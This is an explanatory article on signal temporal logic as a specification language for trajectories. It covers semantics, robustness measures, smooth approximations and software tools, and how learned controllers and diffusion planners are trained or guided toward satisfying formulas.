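# Signal temporal logic as a specification for generative models and learned controllers

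## What does signal temporal logic say about a trajectory?

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating what a quantity that changes over time must do, and when. Typical requirements are "stay at least two metres from every obstacle" and "reach the goal within five seconds". A computer can check any sufficiently long recording of a system's behaviour against a requirement written as an STL formula. The language began in circuit design. Researchers in robotics and automated driving now apply it to generative models, which learn from data to produce whole paths, and to learned controllers, which choose an action at each moment.

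An STL formula divides possible trajectories into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. For example, a model might generate paths for a car pulling into a parking bay. The English instruction "Keep clear of the van and get to the bay quickly" doesn't specify a distance, a deadline, or whether the car must still keep clear of the van after it arrives. An STL formula specifies all three.

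### Trajectories, predicates and operators

A trajectory, also called a signal or trace, consists of the values of one or more real quantities over time, such as the position and speed of a car. It is usually written x, with x_t for the values at time t. In software, a trajectory is normally a list of samples at regular steps, although the original theory treats time as continuous.

The smallest useful formula is a predicate, a condition on the values at one moment. By convention, it is written as a function h that must be at least zero, so "distance d at least 2" becomes d − 2 ≥ 0. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) uses this form. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues, 2025) uses the strict inequality h > 0 instead. The two forms differ only where a path touches the limit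 exactly.

Larger formulas grow out of smaller ones by a short grammar:

φ ::= true | μ | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

A formula φ is the constant "true", a predicate μ, the negation of a formula, two formulas joined by "and", or two formulas joined by "until" (U[a,b]) with a time window from a to b. The formulas being negated or joined can be of any size, so formulas nest. The other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually", F[a,b] φ, stands for true U[a,b] φ. "Always", G[a,b] φ, stands for ¬F[a,b] ¬φ, which means that φ never fails in the window. "Or" and "if … then" are built from "not" and "and", as in propositional logic.

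The true-or-false semantics defines when a trajectory x satisfies a formula φ at time t, written (x, t) ⊨ φ. The definitions below are from Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026), *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*.

| Formula | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| μ | the condition holds now | h(x_t) ≥ 0 |
| G[a,b] φ | φ holds at every time in the window | for all t′ in [t+a, t+b]: (x, t′) ⊨ φ |
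| F[a,b] φ | φ holds at some time in the window | for some t′ in [t+a, t+b]: (x, t′) ⊨ φ |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | φ₂ holds at some time in the window, and φ₁ holds from now up to that time | for some t′ in [t+a, t+b]: (x, t′) ⊨ φ₂, and for all t″ in [t, t′]: (x, t″) ⊨ φ₁ |

A formula is evaluated at time 0 unless another time is given. Each operator's time window starts at the moment that operator is evaluated, so a nested operator's window moves with the time chosen by the outer one. F[0,5] G[0,2] φ means that at some moment in the first five seconds, a two-second stretch begins during which φ holds throughout. G[0,5] F[0,2] φ means that from every moment in the first five seconds, φ holds at some point within the next two seconds. If φ means being at a charging point, a car parked there satisfies the first formula, while a patrol robot that keeps returning there may satisfy only the second.

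### From the order of events to volts and metres

The temporal operators come from software verification and are much older than STL. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) proposed reasoning about sequential and parallel programs through the way events depend on time. The result was linear temporal logic (LTL), in which "always", "eventually" and "until" range over a sequence of steps. An LTL formula can require that every request eventually gets an answer, but not that the answer comes within three seconds, because LTL orders events without measuring the time between them. *Specifying Real-Time Properties with Metric Temporal Logic* (Koymans, 1990) describes metric temporal logic (MTL), which attaches a time interval to each operator. A later variant, metric interval temporal logic (MITL), bars intervals that consist of a single instant. It does so because full MTL is undecidable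 over infinite behaviours, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

All three logics start from propositions that are already true or false, such as "the door is open", but a voltage or a distance is a number. In 2004 Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković created STL by adding numerical predicates to the part of MITL with bounded windows. These predicates turn a real-valued signal into a true-or-false one that the temporal operators can act on. Maler and Ničković also showed how to automatically turn a formula into a monitor, a program that checks signals against it, and tested a prototype on traces from the simulation software Matlab/Simulink.

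Their interest was in chips that mix digital and analog parts. Engineers validated such chips by simulation and often checked the results with handwritten scripts. Ničković (2008), in *Checking Timed and Hybrid Properties*, lists simulation times for individual circuits that run from 2.3 hours to 336 hours, so a monitor that can stop a run as soon as the verdict is certain saves a good deal. A requirement from that field appears in a later overview by Maler and Ničković, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*. A signal x must always stay between −6 and 6, and whenever a trigger rises, x must come within 1 of zero in at most 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300:

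G( |x| < 6 ∧ (trigger rises → F[0,600] G[0,300] |x| < 1) )

The same formula, with different numbers, describes a car settling into its new lane if x is the car's offset from the centre of its lane and the trigger is the end of a lane change.

### A worked example

Suppose the parking model produces a path that lasts five seconds, with one sample per second. Let d be the distance to the obstacle and g the distance to the goal, both in metres. The requirement is to stay at least two metres from the obstacle throughout and to come within one metre of the goal at some point:

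φ = G[0,5](d ≥ 2) ∧ F[0,5](g ≤ 1)

A monitor works from the inside of the formula outwards. It first evaluates each predicate at each sample:

| t (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d (m) | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| d ≥ 2 | true | true | true | true | true | true |
| g (m) | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| g ≤ 1 | false | false | false | false | true | true |

The temporal operator in G[0,5](d ≥ 2) requires "true" in all six columns of the predicate's row, and all six are "true". F[0,5](g ≤ 1) requires only one "true", and there is one at t = 4. Both halves of the "and" hold, so the path satisfies φ. At t = 4 the car is exactly one metre from the goal, where the strict convention of Giacomarra and colleagues would give "false", but the sample at t = 5 satisfies the predicate under either convention.

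The "until" formula (d ≥ 2) U[0,5] (g ≤ 1) is similar to φ but weaker, because it requires the car to keep its distance from the obstacle only until it reaches the goal. The example path satisfies this formula too. If the last value of d were 1 instead of 5, so that the car swung towards the obstacle after reaching the goal, the "until" formula would still hold, with arrival at t = 4, but φ would fail.

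Definitions of "until" also differ at the endpoints of the interval. Suppose instead that d is 1.5 at t = 4, the moment of arrival. Under Uzun and Açıkmeşe's definition, the path violates the "until" formula because d ≥ 2 must hold at arrival too. Maler and Ničković exempt both the starting moment and the moment of arrival, so the same samples satisfy the formula under their definition. Two tools can therefore give opposite results for the same path and formula, and comparing results across papers requires checking which definition each paper uses.

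Six samples also give no information about the times between them. The car is 2.5 m from the obstacle at t = 3 and 3 m at t = 4, but at t = 3.4 it might have been 1.8 m away. Uzun and Açıkmeşe point out that checking only the samples can wrongly accept a trajectory that violates an "always" requirement between samples, and wrongly reject one that meets an "eventually" requirement between samples. A planner that requires the "eventually" event to occur at a sample may therefore return a worse path than necessary.

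The verdict is also binary. A path that passed the obstacle at 2.01 m would satisfy φ just as this one does, and one that passed at 1.99 m would violate it just as a collision would. A second semantics, robustness, replaces the verdict with a number that measures the margin by which a path satisfies or violates φ.

### How long a trajectory has to be

A trajectory has to be long enough to cover the times a formula refers to. For a formula whose windows are all bounded, Lindemann and colleagues use the term formula length for how much future signal is enough to decide it. A predicate has length 0, and an "and" has the length of its longer part. G[a,b] and F[a,b] each add b to the length of the formula inside them, and U[a,b] adds b to the length of the longer of its two parts. The length of φ above is 5 seconds, which is also the length of the example path. Because nested windows add up, checking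 the circuit requirement can take up to 600 + 300 = 900 further time units of signal after each rise of the trigger.

Now suppose the car must reach the goal and stay there for two seconds, written F[0,5] G[0,2](g ≤ 1). The formula's length is 7 seconds, but the path stops at t = 5. No two-second stay can begin at t = 3 or earlier, because g is still 3 m at t = 3. A stay that begins at t = 4 depends on g at t = 6, which is not yet recorded. If the car is still within a metre of the goal at t = 6, the path satisfies the formula; if it has moved away, no two-second stay can begin in time and the path violates the formula. The verdict at t = 5 should therefore be "inconclusive", which Lindemann and colleagues use for a partial trajectory when some continuations satisfy the formula and others violate it. One more sample would settle this case, although the formula's length is two seconds more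 than the path's. A path as long as the formula always suffices for a verdict, but a shorter one is often enough.

Other conventions return true or false from the available samples, which can mislead. Maler and Ničković evaluate a finite signal only over the part of the window that the signal covers, and an "until" or "eventually" that has not come true by the end counts as false. On the first four samples of the example, F[0,5](g ≤ 1) is therefore false, and so is φ, although the full path satisfies it. "Always" errs the other way, because it counts as true if none of the available samples violates it. On the full six samples, F[0,5] G[0,2](g ≤ 1) is true because the two-second window that begins at t = 4 shrinks to one second, so the car satisfies the formula after half the required stay. A program that cuts its windows off at the last sample does the same without warning. Many generative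 models produce paths of a fixed duration, so whoever writes the formula has to compare its length with that duration first.

### Where the trajectories come from

A generative model is a learned function that turns random noise into an output, here a trajectory. Giacomarra and colleagues write it as a map G_θ from a latent space Z of noise inputs to the space X of trajectories, where θ stands for the learned parameters. To produce a trajectory, a program draws a noise vector z, usually from a standard normal distribution, and computes x = G_θ(z). Training adjusts θ until the generated trajectories resemble those in the data. A conditional model takes a second input y, such as the car's starting position. The map is deterministic, so for a given y the trajectories vary only because z does. Giacomarra and colleagues work with generative adversarial networks, which learn in competition with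 a second network that tries to tell real data from generated data, and diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many small steps.

A controller and its surroundings produce a trajectory together. At each step, the controller reads the current state x_t and returns an action u_t, such as a steering angle. The car and the road then determine the next state, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t), where f describes the physics and w_t is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The new state goes back into the controller, forming a closed loop, and the trajectory is the record of its successive states. The six samples in the example would take five rounds. A small steering error in the first round changes the input to the second, and the loop may correct or amplify the error. A claim about a controller's trajectories is therefore also a claim about its surroundings. The same applies to a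 generated path once a car has to drive it, because a controller must follow the path and the driven trajectory can differ from the planned one.

### Three checking problems

The easiest question is whether a given trajectory satisfies φ. The check in the table above took twelve comparisons and two scans. For any formula, the method is to evaluate the predicates and then work up through the operators. As Ničković notes, the monitor can treat the system as a black box and observe only its outputs.

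Proving that every trajectory the system can produce satisfies φ is much harder than checking one, and finding the probability that a trajectory satisfies φ is usually harder still. A toy generator shows how the three problems differ. It has a single noise input z, drawn from a standard normal distribution, which shifts the example path so that every distance to the obstacle changes by 0.5z metres while the distances to the goal stay the same. With z = 0, the output is the path in the table, which satisfies φ. The closest approach to the obstacle is 2.5 + 0.5z metres, so the output satisfies φ exactly when z ≥ −1. Some outputs violate φ because z can fall below −1. The probability that an output satisfies φ is the probability that z ≥ −1, which is about 0.84.

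In the toy example, one line of algebra gives the set of noise inputs that lead to acceptable paths. Giacomarra and colleagues call this the maximal φ-satisfying set, and both of the harder problems reduce to finding it. All outputs satisfy φ if the set covers every noise input that can occur, and the probability of satisfaction is the integral of the noise density over the set. They describe finding the set as generally infeasible for a real generator, which has many noise inputs and uses a large neural network to turn them into a path. Neural network verification tools can help with parts of the problem because they bound a network's output over a whole region of inputs. Complete methods compute the exact minimum and maximum, but they need so much computation that they only work on smaller networks. Incomplete methods replace the network's nonlinear parts with simpler approximations and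 scale further, but their bounds become too loose to use on larger models. For example, if the true closest approach over some region of noise is 2.3 m but the tool can only guarantee 1.1 m, the tool can't prove that the region is safe, even though it is.

Closed loops are harder to verify because a proof needs the function f as well as the controller. Ničković notes that in circuit design even the model of a single transistor comes as a closed library with hundreds of equations, and that some systems have no model at all. For a car in traffic, f would have to include the behavior of the other drivers.

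The probability that a random trajectory satisfies φ can at least be estimated without examining the system's internals. Lindemann and colleagues assume an unknown distribution over trajectories and ask whether this probability is at least 1 − δ, where δ is a failure rate the user chooses. They observe that analytical answers for modern learned systems tend to be too conservative to be useful, which is why many researchers sample trajectories and apply statistics. The samples must come from the same distribution that the system will encounter in use, and finding rare failures takes many samples.

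A probability over all runs can also be a poor guide to the run in progress. In one illustration, a trajectory must stay between 0 and 3 from time 150 to time 250, and the probability that it will is 0.5 before the run starts. After the first 100 time steps, a learned model can predict the current run's outcome with more confidence. Similarly, a car that its manufacturer has certified to meet a specification with probability 0.99 may be on one of the 1% of drives that violate it.

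## How is satisfaction turned into a number?

*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) shows with an example why a true-or-false verdict is not enough. It considers two signals and the requirement that whenever the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. Both signals satisfy the requirement, but the second barely does, and a little added noise makes it fail. The paper therefore defines the robustness ρ for metric temporal logic, which is positive when a trajectory satisfies a formula and negative when it violates the formula. Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler developed versions for STL in 2010.

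### The recursive definition

Robustness follows the grammar of the formula, just as the true-or-false semantics does. Each predicate contributes the value of its function h, and each operator then combines the numbers below it:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | h(x_t) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
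| G[a,b] φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ in [t+a, t+b] |
| F[a,b] φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ in [t+a, t+b] |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | the maximum, over t′ in [t+a, t+b], of min( ρ(φ₂, t′), minimum of ρ(φ₁, t″) over t″ in [t, t′] ) |

"And" and "always" take a minimum because every part has to hold, so the weakest part sets the margin. "Or" and "eventually" take a maximum because one success is enough. "Until" uses both. For each possible time t′, it takes the smaller of φ₂'s margin at t′ and φ₁'s lowest margin up to t′, and then it takes the largest of these values over all t′.

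The parking path had to satisfy φ = G[0,5](d ≥ 2) ∧ F[0,5](g ≤ 1), where d is the distance to the obstacle and g the distance to the goal. The predicate functions are d − 2 and 1 − g:

| t (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d − 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 − g | −9 | −7 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0.3 |

The robustness of the obstacle part is the smallest number in the first row, 0.5. The robustness of the goal part is the largest number in the second row, 0.3. The "and" takes the smaller of the two, so ρ = 0.3. The weaker formula (d ≥ 2) U[0,5] (g ≤ 1) also gets 0.3, because arrival at t = 5 gives min(0.3, 0.5) = 0.3, while arrival at t = 4 gives only min(0, 0.5) = 0.

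The disagreement over the endpoints of "until" also affects the numbers. If d is 1.5 at t = 4, the definition in the table gives the "until" formula a value of −0.5. Fainekos and Pappas leave the starting moment and the moment of arrival out of the inner minimum, and their definition gives 0.

### What the margin guarantees

Fainekos and Pappas measure the distance between two trajectories as the largest gap between them at any moment. A trajectory's true margin is its distance to the nearest trajectories with the opposite verdict. Computing this distance directly is usually impractical because it requires a description of the whole set of satisfying trajectories. They prove that the recursive value ρ never overstates the distance. It follows that ρ is sound, meaning that the trajectory satisfies the formula if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative. It also follows that, if ρ is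 not zero, every trajectory that stays closer than |ρ| to the original at all times has the same verdict.

For the parking path, this means that moving each sampled point by less than 0.3 m in any direction cannot change whether the path satisfies φ. The car still stays more than 2.2 m from the obstacle and is within a metre of the goal at t = 5. So if a controller follows the planned path to within 0.2 m, the driven path also satisfies φ, at least at the sampled times.

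The guarantee depends on what h measures. Fainekos and Pappas take the value of a predicate to be a signed distance, which is how far the current state would have to move to reach the edge of the region where the predicate is true. STL allows any function h with the right sign. An engineer could write the same two requirements with squared distances, as d² ≥ 4 and g² ≤ 1, which are easier to differentiate. The obstacle part then has robustness 6.25 − 4 = 2.25 and the goal part 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, so the overall value is 0.51. The positive sign still correctly shows that the formula is satisfied, but 0.51 is not a distance in metres, and a shift of 0.4 m away from the goal breaks the formula.

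Even with proper distances, ρ can understate the margin. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together, the two intervals cover everything from −2 to 2, so the signal has 2 units of room. Each interval alone leaves only 1, so ρ, which takes the maximum over an "or", is 1. The recursion evaluates the parts of an "or" separately and doesn't account for the larger region they cover together. "Eventually" can cause the same loss, since it is an "or" over time. The value is exact for a satisfied formula built only from predicates, "and" and "always". The parking formula contains an "eventually", but its value is also exact, because moving the last two samples just over 0.3 m away from the goal is enough to violate φ.

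### Units, masking and zero

Suppose the software reports the distance to the goal in centimetres, and the predicate becomes g ≤ 100. At t = 5 the car is 70 cm away, so the goal part has robustness 30. The obstacle part is still 0.5, so the overall value rises from 0.3 to 0.5 although the path hasn't changed. A reader who takes the 0.5 as metres would wrongly conclude that the path could shift by 0.4 m and still satisfy the specification.

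Converting a predicate's units multiplies it by a positive constant, so it cannot change the sign of ρ. It can change which predicate sets the minimum, and so which requirement an optimiser works on. If every predicate is a distance, using one unit throughout avoids the problem. Most driving specifications also contain speeds, accelerations or angles, which cannot be converted to metres. Dividing each predicate by a typical value makes the numbers comparable, but the choice of typical values determines how much speed margin counts the same as a metre of clearance.

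The minimum also depends only on the worst part. If the car passes the obstacle at 2.4 m instead of 2.5 m, the obstacle margin falls from 0.5 to 0.4, but ρ stays at 0.3 until the car passes closer than 2.3 m. Within an "always", a path that comes near the limit once gets the same value as one that stays equally near it throughout. One bad sample can also determine the result. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, 2023) warns that this sensitivity makes robustness a poor measure when the signal is noisy.

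A robustness of exactly zero doesn't determine whether a path satisfies the formula. If the last value of d is 1 instead of 5, the "until" formula from the parking example has robustness 0, because the car arrives at t = 4 exactly one metre from the goal, and arrival at t = 5 comes too late. The path satisfies the formula under the convention h ≥ 0 but violates it under h > 0. The robustness is the same under both conventions because the distance to the edge of a region doesn't depend on whether the edge belongs to the region. Fainekos and Pappas show that robustness can be zero even for a formula that no trajectory can violate. "Always x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0" has robustness 0 for a signal that stays at 0.

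Some later work counts ρ = 0 as satisfied, including *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Han, Verhagen and Tumova, 2025). This is convenient for an optimiser, which handles constraints of the form ρ ≥ 0. Read literally, though, it means that a trajectory with ρ = 0 satisfies both a formula and its negation, because negation flips the sign of ρ and −0 = 0.

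### Shifts in time

The 0.3 m is a poor guide to what happens if the car is late. Suppose the car waits one second before setting off, so every later sample comes one second after its planned time. At t = 5 it is exactly one metre from the goal, and φ still holds under the convention h ≥ 0. With a two-second delay, it is 3 m away at t = 5, and φ fails.

Time robustness measures this kind of tolerance. Donzé and Maler first tried to define it in 2010, and *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) develops it for analysis and controller design. The calculation keeps the minimum and maximum but uses how long a predicate keeps its truth value instead of how far it is from its limit. For delays, this duration is measured backwards from each sample. At t = 5 the predicate g ≤ 1 has been true for one second, and at t = 4 for zero seconds, so F[0,5](g ≤ 1) tolerates a delay of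 one second.

Margins in space and in time can differ widely. A car that gets to 0.95 m from the goal at t = 1 and stays there has a goal margin of only 5 cm, but it can start four seconds late and still meet the deadline. If the obstacle also moves, delaying only the car can change the values of d as well as their timing, because the obstacle is in a different place when the car reaches each point. How much delay is tolerable then depends on which signals are late.

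### Why learning needs a smoother number

Programs that train neural networks or improve a path step by step usually follow a gradient, the derivative of a score with respect to each number they can adjust. Robustness is hard to use this way because it can depend on a single value. In the parking path, only the last of the twelve distances affects ρ. The derivative is −1 for that distance and 0 for the other eleven, so the gradient gives no information about how to change them. Where two values tie for the minimum or maximum, the derivative may not exist. *Neural Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Encoder-Decoder Structured Networks* (Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) gives these nested minimums and maximums as the reason gradient methods cannot be applied directly to the original definition.

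Their substitute, a common one, is the log-sum-exp approximation:

max(a₁, …, aₙ) ≈ (1/β) ln( e^(βa₁) + … + e^(βaₙ) )

min(a₁, …, aₙ) ≈ −(1/β) ln( e^(−βa₁) + … + e^(−βaₙ) )

The user chooses the sharpness β, a positive number. Every input now affects the result, with the largest values counting most in the maximum and the smallest in the minimum. As β grows, the result approaches the true maximum or minimum.

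At any finite β, however, the smooth maximum overestimates the true maximum, by up to (ln n)/β when all n values are equal. Suppose a path has two samples and misses the goal region by 0.2 m at both. The true robustness of "eventually in the region" is −0.2. At β = 2 the approximation gives −0.2 + (ln 2)/2, or about +0.15. The score is positive even though the car never reached the region, so the approximation is unsound.

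The smooth minimum, by contrast, is always lower than the true minimum. Both errors affect the parking formula. At β = 2, the obstacle part is 0.21 instead of 0.5, and the goal part is 0.52 instead of 0.3. The smooth minimum of those two values is about −0.01, which indicates a slight violation even though the path satisfies φ with 0.3 m to spare.

### Keeping the sign right

The simplest correction is to increase β, which sharpens the approximation. For the two misses of 0.2 m, the sign is right once (ln 2)/β falls below 0.2, at β ≈ 3.5. A path with a thousand samples, all 0.2 m short, needs β ≈ 35, and smaller misses need a larger β still, so no single value works for every path. Han and colleagues note that large values make the exponentials grow so fast that the computation becomes unstable. A very sharp approximation also puts nearly all of the gradient on one sample again, which was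 the original difficulty. Leung and colleagues suggest changing β gradually during the optimisation.

Another option is to make sure that all errors go in the safe direction. Han and colleagues describe a method that Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin published in 2020. It keeps log-sum-exp for the minimum, which is always too low anyway, but replaces the maximum with a weighted average in which larger values get exponentially larger weights. An average can't exceed the largest value, so a positive score now implies satisfaction. The table compares the two methods, with the same sharpness in both of their formulas:

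| Case | True robustness | Log-sum-exp, β = 2 | Log-sum-exp, β = 10 | Weighted maximum, β = 2 | Weighted maximum, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two misses of 0.2 m under F | −0.20 | +0.15 | −0.13 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Parking path and φ | 0.30 | −0.01 | 0.29 | −0.15 | 0.27 |

The weighted maximum never gives a positive score to a path that violates the formula, but at β = 2 it gives the satisfying path a more negative score than log-sum-exp does. A planner that requires a positive score would discard paths that satisfy the formula, and Han and colleagues prove that some error of this kind is unavoidable in general.

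Robustness can also be defined with averaging, so that the score reflects more than the worst moment. Leung and colleagues define an integral form, a weighted sum of the margins over a window. With equal weights that add up to one, the obstacle margins of the parking path average 1.92. This average changes if the car passes the obstacle at 2.4 m instead of 2.5 m. But it would still be 1.75 if the car violated the requirement by coming within 1.5 m of the obstacle at t = 3. The integral form therefore suits requirements that can be violated briefly. In a planning experiment, Leung and colleagues used it in place of "stay in this box for five time steps", which made the path and control inputs smoother. They kept the ordinary "always" for the region the robot must never enter.

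Other averaged forms of robustness still indicate by their sign whether a signal satisfies the formula. According to Han and colleagues, the arithmetic-geometric mean robustness that Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta introduced in 2019 is sound but not smooth everywhere. *Average based Robustness for Continuous Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2024) extends averaging to continuous-time signals.

Han and colleagues themselves avoid the approximation error altogether by rewriting the minimum and maximum as constraints. They introduce an extra variable δ for the robustness and ask the solver to make it large. The minimum of several values is at least δ exactly when each of them is at least δ, which gives one smooth constraint per value. For a maximum, the solver also chooses non-negative weights λ₁, …, λₙ that add up to 1, and the constraint is

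λ₁a₁ + … + λₙaₙ ≥ δ

The weighted sum can't exceed the largest value, and it equals the largest value when that value gets all the weight. Weights that make the sum at least δ therefore exist exactly when the largest value is at least δ. For the parking path, the solver can put all the weight on t = 5 and reach 0.3. For the two misses of 0.2 m, every choice of weights gives −0.2, so no choice produces a false success. Applying the two rules to every operator in the formula adds variables and constraints in proportion to the number of operator evaluations.

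In simulations of a mobile robot in the plane, Han and colleagues compared their exact reformulation with the smooth approximation by Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin and with mixed-integer programming, which encodes each choice as a yes-or-no variable and finds the global optimum when the robot's dynamics are linear and the predicates convex. In a task with two targets and 50 time steps, mixed-integer programming took 470 seconds. The exact reformulation took 5.1 seconds and came within 0.01 of the same optimal value, while the smooth approximation took 5.2 seconds and came within 0.03. In a puzzle with doors, also with 50 steps, the exact method found a better solution than the approximation (12.58 against 14.00, where lower is better) but took 569 seconds against 10, and at 75 steps it reached the ten-minute limit.

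With nonlinear dynamics and 100 random starting guesses, the exact method failed to find a solution 19 times and the approximation 14 times. Their best paths had almost the same true robustness, 0.80 and 0.79. As Han and colleagues acknowledge, an exact formulation doesn't guarantee that a solver will find the best path. The exact formulation also needs a solver that handles constraints, so it doesn't directly replace the smooth score that a neural network trains on.

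### Software for computing robustness and its gradient

Training a network on robustness requires a program that can compute ρ and its derivatives for any formula. STLCG, a toolbox by Leung and colleagues, turns the formula into a computation graph, a network of elementary operations that the software library PyTorch can differentiate automatically. Predicates are at the bottom of the graph and the outermost operator is at the top. Each operator outputs a robustness trace, the list of robustness values for every possible starting time. For the signal 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 1 and the formula F[0,2](s > 0), the trace is 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 1. "Always" and "eventually" take one pass through the signal, while the amount of computation for "until" can grow with the square of the signal's length. The user can choose either the true minimum and maximum or smooth versions of them.

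When a window runs past the end of the signal, STLCG repeats the last robustness value by default, though the user can choose a different padding value. Like cutting the window off, repeating the last value can make an unfinished stay at the goal look complete. On the parking path, repeating the last margin of 0.3 gives F[0,5] G[0,2](g ≤ 1) a robustness of 0.3.

STLCG and its masking-based 2025 successor, STLCG++ (Kapoor, Mizuta, Kang and Leung), assume samples at equal intervals. Chevallier, Smola and colleagues removed that assumption in *GradSTL* (2025). Their program moves along the signal sample by sample and subtracts each actual time gap from the limits of the window to determine whether the current sample falls inside. They wrote the definitions in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and used it to prove the semantics sound and the derivative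 correct. Isabelle then generated the executable code from those definitions, which removes most opportunities for programming errors. In a demonstration, a simulated medical robot had to fetch medicine, bring it to a bedside and return to its dock within 50 seconds while avoiding furniture and keeping to a speed limit. An irregularly sampled path that initially cut through the furniture satisfied the formula after 500 rounds of optimisation.

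The soundness theorem covers the limit in which the smoothing disappears. GradSTL uses log-sum-exp with a parameter γ equal to 1/β. At γ = 0.5, its smooth maximum of two values of −0.2 is +0.15, although the true maximum is −0.2. A user who trains with smoothing therefore has to recheck the final path with the true minimum and maximum.

The proof doesn't ensure consistent units either. Chevallier and colleagues test whether a sample lies in the window by including the window's time limit in the same minimums and maximums as the predicate values, so seconds are compared with metres. Suppose the parking car is only 0.5 m from the obstacle at t = 1 and at least 2 m away at every other sample. The standard robustness of G[0,5](d ≥ 2) is −1.5. With smoothing switched off, GradSTL's definition gives max(−1, −1.5) = −1, where −1 is the negated time in seconds since the window opened. Both numbers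 correctly indicate a violation, but only the first gives its size in metres.

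## How are learned controllers and generators steered toward a formula?

A smoothed robustness score gives a learning program a quantity to increase. Developers can use the score during training, so that the finished network tends to produce trajectories that satisfy the formula. They can also take a network trained without the formula and use the score to correct each output as the network produces it, a method called guidance. Training does the heavy computation in advance but usually ties the network to the formulas it was trained on. Guidance can use a new formula at any time but needs extra computation for every output.

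### Training a controller on robustness

If the developer has a differentiable model of the physics f, training can follow the gradient directly. The program simulates the controller over the formula's time horizon, computes ρ for the trajectory, and passes the derivative of ρ back through every state and action to the controller's parameters. Training minimises a loss, so the simplest choice is −ρ. Meng and Fan (2024), in *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic*, tried max(0, 0.5 − ρ) in one version of their driving system. A trajectory with ρ = 0.3 then has a loss of 0.2, and any trajectory with ρ of at least 0.5 has a loss of zero, so training doesn't keep widening its margin.

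Reinforcement learning works without a model of f. The program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that led to a higher total reward. Standard methods assume that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, an assumption called the Markov property. STL formulas break this assumption. Suppose a driver has to stop at a ticket machine and then reach a parking bay within a minute. A car halfway between the two should go on to the bay if the driver has a ticket and turn back if not. Its position and speed are the same in both cases, so a controller that receives only these can't choose correctly.

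The remedy is to add memory to the state. For the parking formula G[0,5](d ≥ 2) ∧ F[0,5](g ≤ 1), a clock and two extra numbers are enough, the lowest obstacle margin so far and the highest goal margin so far:

m_t = min(m_{t−1}, d_t − 2)

M_t = max(M_{t−1}, 1 − g_t)

The program gives no reward until t = 5, when it gives the smaller of the two numbers. On the example path, that is min(0.5, 0.3) = 0.3, the same as ρ. Nested formulas need more memory. For F[0,5] G[0,2](g ≤ 1), with one sample per second, the program has to store the two previous goal margins to find the lowest of the last three. It also has to store the highest such minimum so far. At ten samples per second, it would have to store 20 previous margins.

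*Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray et al., 2016) defines each state of the learning problem as a stretch of recent history. It also uses the log-sum-exp approximation to replace the outermost minimum or maximum with a sum of rewards, which standard methods can handle. *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) scores each finished attempt as a whole, using the robustness of a related logic without time windows as the reward. In simulation, learning was faster and robustness higher than with hand-written rewards, and a Baxter robot learned to place toast. The method trains on robustness, though, so comparing robustness favours it and is weaker evidence about other qualities of the behaviour.

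A recurrent network passes a memory from each step to the next and can learn what to store in it. Liu, Mehdipour and Belta trained recurrent controllers for STL in 2021. The encoder-decoder controllers of Hashimoto and colleagues also take the formula as an input, so one network can handle several formulas. In *TeLoGraF*, Meng and Fan (2025) note that this method needs a differentiable environment and that its formulas were fairly short and contained no obstacles. In *Zero-Shot Trajectory Planning for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025) say that reinforcement learning often struggles with long STL tasks and generalises poorly across tasks.

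### One guided denoising step

A diffusion model turns noise into a trajectory over many small steps, and guidance adds a correction to each step. Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation*, used the gradient of ρ as the correction. Their simulator, CTG, generates the behaviour of cars around a self-driving vehicle under test, and later STL systems use it as a baseline. It takes 100 denoising steps. At each one, the program holds a noisy sequence of accelerations and turning rates, and does the following:

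1. The network takes the noisy sequence, a local map and the recent positions of nearby cars, and predicts a less noisy sequence μ.
2. A simple model of vehicle motion converts μ into positions and speeds.
3. A differentiable STL program computes ρ for those positions and speeds.
4. The program computes the gradient ∇ρ with respect to every acceleration and turning rate in μ.
5. It moves μ a short way in that direction, μ′ = μ + α∇ρ, where α sets the strength of the guidance, and caps the size of the change.
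6. It adds a little fresh noise to μ′ and passes the result to the next step.

CTG runs this procedure for several samples at once and keeps the one that best satisfies the rule, a step Zhong and colleagues call filtration. Because the positions always come from the vehicle model, guidance can't make a car jump sideways.

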